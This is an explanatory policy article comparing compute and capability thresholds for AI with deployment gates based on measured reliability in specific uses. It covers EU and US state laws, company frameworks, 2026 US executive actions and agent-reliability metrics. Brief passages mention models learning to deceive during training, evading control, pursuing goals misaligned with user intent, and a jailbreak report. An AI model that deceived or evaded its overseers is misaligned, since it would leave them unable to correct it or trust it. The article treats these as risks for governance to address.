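# Gating AI deployment on demonstrated reliability rather than on capability thresholds

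## What a deployment gate is and what it can test

A deployment gate is a rule that keeps a system out of use until someone shows that it meets a stated condition. Regulators approve aircraft, medical devices and driverless cars this way. The maker produces evidence that the product works reliably, and the product enters service once the regulator accepts that evidence.

Most government and company rules for advanced AI take effect when a model crosses a threshold, based either on the amount of computation used to train it or on what it can do, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon. Some researchers who study AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as databases and payment software) now suggest adding a requirement borrowed from aviation. An organisation would let an agent do a particular job only after measuring how reliably it does that job.

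### Triggers and gates

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that subjects whoever exceeds a fixed value to more regulatory scrutiny. In one of its examples, a US bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important and gets closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. The bank does not have to prove anything before it makes its next loan. Such a rule is a trigger that determines who is examined and what duties they take on, but not whether they may go ahead. The EU's AI Act uses training compute in the same way. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its provider has to evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

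A deployment gate is a requirement that a system must meet before it can be deployed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a safety target from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A target like this becomes a gate when a manufacturer must show that the design meets it before the aircraft carries passengers.

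Company policies on dangerous capabilities use thresholds both to trigger new duties and to hold back release until those duties are met. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as requiring stronger security and deployment controls once a model crosses a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues point out that such a threshold also determines when a risky activity may proceed. The model must either be below the threshold or have adequate safety measures in place.

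The difference matters most when there is little evidence. Below a trigger, a system can go to market untested. A capability threshold also favors release, because a model passes if testers find no dangerous capability, whether it has none or they failed to elicit it. A reliability gate keeps a system off the market until someone has built up a record of it working. A bad system can still pass by luck, but the regulator can make that less likely by requiring a longer record.

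The term "deployment gate" does not yet have a settled meaning. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) uses it for a single number that a firm computes before deployment by asking the system each test question repeatedly (ten times, for example). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a broader concept, "validated deployment", in which the criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent depend on its autonomy, the sensitivity of its domain and the scope of what it can do.

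### Four things a rule can measure

Training compute is the easiest to measure, and a developer can forecast it before there is a finished model to test. Koessler and colleagues call it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

Capability tests check whether a model can, for instance, find software vulnerabilities or guide someone through making a toxin. They capture only part of the risk, because harm also depends heavily on factors such as how many malicious actors have access to the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues still make capability the main trigger for extra safety measures, because it is easier to evaluate than risk.

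A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI, the limit might be that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than some number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are the most principled kind of threshold, but in 2024 Koessler and colleagues judged the estimates behind them too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They proposed using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds instead. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, model how capabilities could lead to harm, and set its capability threshold where the estimated risk passes the limit.

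Reliability is how dependably a system performs a stated function under stated conditions, including how it behaves when it fails. It is separate from dangerous capability. A model that gave correct weapon-making instructions every time would be perfectly reliable and still dangerous. An unreliable system can also cause harm without any dangerous capability. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, told a grieving customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay damages. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the main attempt so far to measure reliability in agents, treats it as independent of raw capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be highly reliable within its limits.

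### Model, developer or deployed system

Compute and capability thresholds usually apply to a model. A rule can instead apply to the developer, as part of California's frontier AI law does. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a "large frontier developer" is one with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. A rule can also apply to the deployed system, meaning a model together with its tools and permissions in a particular setting.

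Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating developers. They would trigger regulation by something like a company's annual spending on AI research, partly because the properties of models change too quickly for a statute to track. Some of the risks that worry them also don't come from any single model, such as an insider sabotaging a safety-critical system within the company. They object to regulating uses because compliance costs fall on everyone who wants to use AI, which deters adoption and so burdens developers too. This objection is directly relevant to reliability gates. The California working group was warier of developer-level thresholds. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), it cautioned that criteria such as headcount could miss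 key players, and noted that training compute might be the most attractive option.

There is much less choice for reliability. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) attach every reliability claim to one deployment, identified by its model version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner. They observe that an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. A vendor can supply useful evidence about a product but cannot certify what a customer will connect it to.

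### What a reliability claim contains

Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this definition to AI by requiring any reliability claim to come with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

The definition of failure has to cover how the system reached its result as well as the result. Suppose an airline's AI agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so no harm followed, but it is still a failure because the next caller may have guessed the reference. Conversely, Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case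 to a person.

The operating envelope is the range of users, inputs, tools and surroundings in which the claim is meant to hold. It includes how far those conditions may drift and what hostile inputs the system should withstand.

Evidence of reliability comes from tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards, and it lapses when conditions change materially. A new model version or an altered prompt can be enough, so the operator has to document each change and retest whatever it affects. Failures also have to be measured against exposure, such as miles driven. In the reports Pan and colleagues studied from four companies testing driverless cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo recorded the most disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) at 224, while Zoox recorded 58. But Waymo had the lowest rate per thousand miles, at 0.083, and Zoox had the highest, at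 0.593. The choice of which failure to count also matters, because a disengagement is not a crash and a car can behave dangerously without disengaging.

General-purpose agents may not be able to meet this standard yet. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition does not transfer directly, because an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time, and because the field has not agreed on what counts as failure. They prefer to measure behaviour now while the formal definitions develop. An authority running a gate cannot certify performance under conditions that nobody can write down, though this is less of a problem for agents with narrower jobs.

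### One model at two refund desks

Two firms might license the same model and use it very differently. At the first, the model reads a customer's complaint and drafts a letter granting or refusing a refund, which a clerk corrects and sends. At the second, the model has access to the payment system and issues refunds overnight with nobody watching. These uses fall far apart on the scales that Hsu and colleagues devised for banks, which run from T0 to T4 for autonomy and from A1 to A12 for kinds of action.

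| | Drafting for a clerk | Issuing refunds unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Same | Same |
| Model's capability | Same | Same |
| Autonomy tier | T1: a person invokes each action | T4: no approval at the time |
| Action class | A3: draft for a person | A9: move funds |
| Reversibility | Full | None |
| What catches an error | The clerk | Limits built into the software |

Compute and capability thresholds cannot distinguish between these desks, even though the second needs a much more reliable model. Let *p* be the share of cases the model gets wrong and *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches. Errors then reach customers at a rate of *p*(1 − *c*). Suppose, for illustration, that the model is wrong in 10% of cases and the clerk at the first desk catches 95% of the mistakes. Customers there see an error in 0.5% of cases, compared with 10% at the desk without a clerk.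 To match the first desk, the unattended model would have to be wrong one-twentieth as often.

Rabanser and colleagues call the first arrangement augmentation and the second automation, and they want reliability requirements to rise with autonomy. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. If the failures were predictable, for example if they all involved purchases in a foreign currency, the second firm could send those cases to a person and automate the others. It can't do that with an agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts, because nothing in the request shows which attempts will fail.

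The clerk helps only while actually reading. If the catch rate drops to 50%, the first desk lets through 50 errors per 1,000. People who supervise a system that is usually right tend to become inattentive, so Hsu and colleagues classify a deployment by its approval logs. If an agent carries out multi-step work and reviewers accept its proposals automatically, they move the deployment up a tier, regardless of its settings. They suggest occasionally inserting harmless wrong proposals to see how many the reviewers catch. They also note that a well-built unattended system, with tested limits on the damage it can do, may be safer than one that relies on an inattentive person. At the second desk, a low cap on each refund would be one such limit.

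Pan and colleagues would begin with tasks that a person confirms and hold back irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in the field. The first desk could therefore provide some of the evidence for the second, since every correction the clerk makes is a recorded failure. It couldn't provide all of it, because connecting the model to the payment system changes the configuration, and their rule requires fresh tests of the affected parts.

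### Who favours what

There is a fair amount of agreement on using compute as a first filter. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues call compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a promising complement. Koessler and colleagues take a similar view. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute as a pre-screen but objects that it doesn't govern anything that happens after training. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* goes further and would judge a system by how well it fits its intended application.

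The Princeton group behind the agent measurements makes the clearest call for a reliability gate. Its *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to the US government's AI standards centre, recommends that organisations set reliability thresholds to suit each deployment context and require agents to meet them before leaving the sandbox. For autonomous operation in critical infrastructure, the group expects the threshold to be between 99.9% and 99.999%.

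Rabanser and colleagues call reliability necessary but not sufficient for deployment, and warn that people could justify premature deployment by treating it as sufficient. Their measurements leave out deliberate attacks, and an agent could score well on consistency, robustness and calibration "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". They want reliability evaluation to complement human oversight, sandboxed testing and incident monitoring.

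## How compute and capability thresholds work and what they miss

Most laws on advanced AI classify models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications). Company safety policies classify models by what they can do once trained, and the US government has done the same since June 2026.

### Estimating training compute

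A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable values, and tokens are the word fragments it reads during training. For each token, the model multiplies every parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

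Suppose two models each learn from 15 trillion tokens. One has 70 billion parameters:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The other has 400 billion:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The smaller model is at 63% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and the larger one is at 3.6 times that threshold. But the larger model is at only 36% of the 10²⁶ threshold that California, New York and Illinois use, and would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross it with the same data. So EU regulators presume that the 400-billion-parameter model poses systemic risk, while the three state laws don't count it as a frontier model.

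The answer also depends on which operations count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) would count only the main training run, because research relating compute to performance uses that number and because developers fine-tune a model many times afterwards. The state laws also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act also adds the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which could put the smaller model over the threshold. If a 400-billion-parameter model generated 5 trillion of the smaller model's 15 trillion training tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that would add 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵.

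### What each line requires

A provider whose model crosses the EU threshold has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, evaluate the model, report incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

The three state laws follow one template, which began with California's SB 53. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, a developer that passes 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The report must list the model's intended uses, but the developer doesn't have to show that the model works in any of them.

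Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model assisting with weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An ordinary malfunction, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier, falls outside the definition however often it happens.

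| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Extra test for the heaviest duties | None | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Duty that sets it apart | Notify the Commission and reduce systemic risk | Yearly official review of the definitions | Disclosure statement on file with the state | Yearly outside audit from 2028 |

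New York comes closest to gating deployment. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, so a developer could file a complete and accurate one for a model that nobody had tested.

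Illinois has a slower timetable. SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But the law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, doesn't require large developers to have a published framework until the start of 2028.

The states' 10²⁶ threshold has not changed, although the tests around it have. New York's law originally covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million in compute, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) records that the final version dropped this test to match California. California's technology department must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business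 and Professions Code* page listed no report as filed, and the legislature would still have to make any change.

The European Commission has more freedom because it can amend the EU's threshold itself through a delegated act, as the Center for Data Innovation points out. The threshold was still 10²⁵ when the duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. The US federal government also had a threshold, 10²⁶, which triggered reporting duties under President Biden's 2023 executive order until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

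### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators have no better way than training compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. As the error falls, capabilities tend to rise. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and its failures matter more because more people rely on it.

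Compute is also hard to hide. One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 5,300 of these chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company that rents out that much hardware can check the compute a developer reports without seeing its code or data. Using less compute to evade a threshold is mostly self-defeating because it tends to produce a weaker model.

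The estimate is also available before training begins, and because compute costs money, a high line mostly spares small firms.

Heim and Koessler want the compute threshold to give regulators a view of the riskiest models and to make sure that companies put enough effort into understanding them. They would allow precautionary safeguards above the threshold if a developer can remove them once they prove unnecessary. But they would generally not use compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. They would base that decision on measures such as capability tests, which are more precise but harder to carry out. They think most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on training compute.

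### What the count leaves out

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and performs better with more time to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan base much of their argument against compute triggers on it. A 70-billion-parameter model spends about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on writing 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as much on 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The longer reasoning may produce a far better answer, but it doesn't change the model's training compute, so the model's legal status stays the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan judged in 2025 that this inference compute (computation when the model is in use) was likely to contribute as much to frontier capabilities as training compute. Caputo (2025) sees increasing evidence that progress through ever larger initial training runs is ending, and warns of serious consequences for rules that assume it will continue.

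Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At those rates, the 70-billion-parameter model, which is below both legal thresholds, would perform like one trained with between 3.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The top of that range is above both thresholds. They propose combining compute with other measures as the scaling laws weaken, and keeping compute for the initial screening because it is still the measure regulators can get earliest.

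Distillation causes a different problem, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs and give it much of the large model's skill with a fraction of the compute. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model generates 2 trillion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model is trained on them. Training the small model takes about 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the EU line. Including the compute used to generate the tokens brings the total to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 17% of the line. The total would reach the line only if a regulator also counted the large model's training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan show how awkward such counting gets. They ask whether, if an AI system helps discover a better design, every later model with that design inherits the system's compute.

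This problem is partly offset because the large model usually crosses the threshold first, which gives regulators some warning of what a distilled copy might do, and because the copy is often weaker than the original. The warning helps less when the two models come from different companies, since the second developer may have no obligations to the regulator. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, some of which they would leave to other kinds of AI regulation.

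Cheaper chips let more firms cross a fixed compute threshold, including firms far behind the frontier. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, for example, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2027, which is below the state laws' threshold.

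It isn't obvious whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler would consider lowering it as algorithms improve, and raising it if models just above it turn out to pose little risk or if the rules begin to burden small developers. Another reason to raise it would be if society became better at withstanding attacks.

Developers can also structure a training run to stay below a compute threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes this problem and calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". Even an honest developer has to decide whether to count a run that failed halfway and started again, and two states might answer that differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

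A developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold pays for some tests and paperwork, but if a dangerous model stays below it, the law may never require anyone to examine it. The "first filter" defence therefore works well for the harmless model but poorly for the dangerous one, since no later stage can catch a model that the filter has missed.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these measurement problems by regulating the company. Their sample statute applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A legislator can understand a research budget more easily than a training run, and the duties could cover conduct largely unrelated to any one model's size, such as how a company protects its algorithmic secrets or whether it quietly abolishes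 an internal safety body.

They compare AI developers to banks and contrast both with drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a manufacturer's later actions don't usually make a drug that has already shipped riskier. A bank's failure, however, can make a safe product dangerous overnight. The comparison also raises a problem for a reliability gate, because a vendor can change a hosted model after its customer has finished testing it.

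Ball and Ramakrishnan's case against use-based rules goes beyond compliance costs. If a model learns to deceive during training, the flaw is already there when a business buys access, and the buyer is unlikely to find it. They also doubt that lawmakers can foresee the important uses of a general-purpose model, as use-based rules would require. They accept that rules for particular uses will sometimes be justified, but reject use-based regulation as the first resort for frontier models.

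The state laws already mix the two approaches, imposing the heaviest duties only on developers with both a large training run and large revenue. A laboratory that spends billions but sells almost nothing would face only the lighter duties, whereas a trigger based on spending would subject it to the heaviest ones too. Neither version would cover a small firm that distils a powerful model on a modest budget. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that additional legislation may be needed.

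### How a capability threshold works

The state laws let companies decide which capabilities are dangerous. A large developer's framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards follow, and how it reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. If a developer fails to comply with its own framework, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

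OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework illustrates the steps. The company starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and what currently stops them. In one, someone with a basic technical background wants to make a known biological weapon but lacks the expertise. OpenAI then evaluates whether its AI model could provide that expertise. Testers can ask the model questions about laboratory work, have specialists try to get dangerous advice from it, or compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

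A model reaches the "High" capability threshold in this area if it can give such a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Because the threshold is a description rather than a test score, staff have to judge whether the test results show that a model meets it. If they decide that it does, OpenAI can deploy the model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. These might include filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring for suspicious accounts and tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). At a higher level, "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development.

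Each step depends on the one before. If the threat model leaves out a route to harm, nobody writes a test for it, and a model that could cause harm that way passes.

Google DeepMind sets early-warning tests below its critical capability levels, so that it has time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches those levels. Companies can also change the rules they set for themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened the connection between threshold and safeguard when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry would have to do.

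### Why a negative result proves little

Testers can miss a dangerous capability if they use poor prompts, give the model no tools or stop too early. If they test only a plain version of the model, they also won't measure the abilities that users later add with better tools and further training. Such additions can produce the 5- to 20-fold gains that Heim and Koessler cite.

The number of attempts also matters. If a model completes some step of an attack on 1% of tries, testers who try ten times have less than a 10% chance of seeing it succeed. An attacker who tries 500 times and can recognise a success has a better than 99% chance. Testers can narrow the gap by making more attempts and by fine-tuning the model to perform as well as it can, but they still have to guess how much effort a determined attacker would make.

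Companies cannot always tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule that out as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

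This reverses the burden of proof. The model gets the strict safeguards unless testers can show that it is safe without them, which is closer to how a reliability gate works. The drawback is that the threshold matters less and less. Once every new model is too capable for its developer to rule out dangerous capabilities, whether a release is acceptable depends on the safeguards, and the company needs evidence that they hold up against people trying to break them.

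Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that a law that takes effect only when a model shows a dangerous capability would give developers a reason not to look for one. They note that dangerous properties, if they arise, are likely to arise during training, when developers find it hardest to tell what a model can do. A compute trigger avoids both problems because the duty to investigate doesn't depend on what the developer finds. This is probably the best argument for using the two kinds of threshold in sequence, with compute determining who must test and capability determining what safeguards they need.

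### Why risk would be the better measure

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because harm depends on more than capability. A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how far risk and capability can diverge.

Suppose a regulator decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. If fifty criminal groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a 0.1% chance of success without the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. If the model lifts each group's chance to 0.12%, the yearly figure rises to 5.8%, an increase of just under one point, so the model passes.

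Now suppose that 200 groups are trying. The same model raises the yearly chance from 18.1% to 21.3%, an increase of more than three points, so it fails. It would still pass a capability threshold set on the assumption of fifty groups, because its capabilities have not changed.

With a risk threshold, a company must also state how much harm it will accept, and it can compare very different dangers on one scale. The risk estimate can also reflect how well safeguards work. If filters stopped half the groups from getting any help, the estimate would fall accordingly.

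The calculation also shows why Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to base decisions on risk estimates alone. The result depended on the number of criminal groups, which nobody knows to within a factor of four. Each group's chance of success is at least as hard to estimate, and there are very few past biological attacks to learn from. As a compromise, they propose using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk, because the public bears most of the harm when a company sets it too high.

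Under that compromise, whoever sets a capability threshold has to revisit it when the threats or defences change, even if no new model has come out.

### How the US government controlled releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had breakthrough hacking abilities, and gave access to only a small group of partners. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

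This is a capability threshold with an unusual consequence. The order invites the developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and to work with officials on choosing those partners, but it requires no safeguard. Participation is voluntary, and under one clause the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part or officials drew the criteria too narrowly.

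Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the action. Officials made the decision without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The models returned on July 1.

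OpenAI had planned to open its next release, GPT-5.6, to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes a July 8 report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Later that month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the government was deciding which companies could use the newest models early. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't give approval for AI releases.

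Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, again calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports much of his description. One company lost its two most advanced models to export controls, and two weeks later its main competitor held back a launch at officials' request. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) also reported that industry executives thought it risky to bypass the voluntary review. The legal basis for a licensing system is weaker. Just Security argues that compulsory licensing would need either an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress.

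Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August. Ramkumar's sources said it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and they expected companies and the White House to disagree about which models qualify. By mid-October the administration had not published it, and Conner's questions included which models it covers and whether developers can still share a covered model with other governments.

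A deployment gate needs a condition that an applicant can read and try to meet. Here the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished. A developer can ask officials whether its model is covered, but there is no public standard for what evidence would be enough for release.

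## How reliability in a particular use is measured

The most developed set of reliability measurements for AI agents comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who compared how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and process control treat reliability. All four industries are concerned with consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers turned these concerns into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. A tester can calculate them by running an agent repeatedly on tasks with known answers.

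### Consistency

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it gets the same task again under the same conditions. The main metric, outcome consistency, looks only at success and failure. If p̂ is the share of runs on a task that succeed, the score for that task is:

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

Each task is scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of identical runs that succeed, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, three successes give 0.04, four give 0.36, and five give 1. Five failures also give 1, because the metric measures repeatability, not success.

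A single accuracy figure doesn't show how failures are distributed across cases. Suppose two refund agents each succeed in 80% of runs. One always succeeds on eight of ten equally common types of case and always fails on the other two, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every case.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5: at least one success in five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |
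| pass^5: success on all five attempts | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

If an agent has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k, and the chance that all of them succeed (pass^k) is *p*^k. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several times and keep the best result, while pass^k suits a refund desk, where each customer gets one attempt and the firm needs all of them to work. Pan and colleagues also recommend reporting success on all of *k* attempts, since an average measures only capability.

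Running each task only five times makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. The agent in the table would, by luck, succeed in all five runs on about a third of its tasks, and each of those tasks would score 1. With five runs, its expected score is 0.49 instead of the correct 0.36. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2. More runs per task reduce this error.

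The formula corrects an error that four outside readers found in the first preprint. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the preprint overestimated the variation between runs by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs the factor is 1.25, which pushed the score for any mixed result below zero, and the software then raised it to zero. Four successes in five therefore scored the same as three. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 in the preprint. In the final version, which also covers newer models, it ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 when averaged over both sets of test tasks. A firm that based a minimum score on the preprint's results would need to revise it.

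Other metrics compare the steps an agent takes in different runs. Suppose that on Monday the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy, verifies the customer's identity and pays, but on Tuesday it pays before verifying. One trajectory metric compares how often each kind of action occurs, and it gives 1 because both runs contain the same four actions. Another counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer one and subtracts the result from 1. Here it takes two edits and each sequence has four steps, so the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. An auditor would care about the order, because on Tuesday the agent paid someone whose identity it had not yet verified.

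Resource consistency covers variation in cost, time and computation. It equals e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. If the cost of handling a refund has a standard deviation equal to half its mean, the score is about 0.61.

Rabanser and colleagues give outcomes, trajectories and resources equal weight in the overall consistency score, but they don't think every use needs consistency in all three. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be very consistent but not very useful.

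### Robustness

Robustness is how well an agent's accuracy holds up when conditions change:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1

If the refund agent handles 80% of neatly written requests correctly, but only 68% when customers write the same requests in their own words, its prompt robustness is 0.85. Environment robustness covers format changes that don't affect meaning, such as a renamed database field or a date written as "Jan 15, 2025" instead of 2025-01-15. Fault robustness covers tools that time out or return errors.

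The ratio compares totals, so it can miss changes in which tasks fail. An agent that fails on ten requests as originally worded and on ten different ones after rewording still scores a perfect 1. A firm relying on this metric should also look at results task by task.

### Predictability

Predictability is whether an agent can flag its likely failures. To measure it, the Princeton team asks the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded.

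Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. An agent should succeed on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. To score calibration, testers group tasks by stated confidence, average the gaps between confidence and success rate across the groups, and subtract that average from 1.

Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. Testers pair every success with every failure and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and guessing would give about 0.5.

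An agent can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers. Suppose two refund agents each get 70% of cases right. One gives a confidence of 70% every time. The other gives 95% for the cases it got right and 30% for the cases it got wrong.

| | Flat agent | Sharp agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Discrimination | No better than chance | 1.00 |
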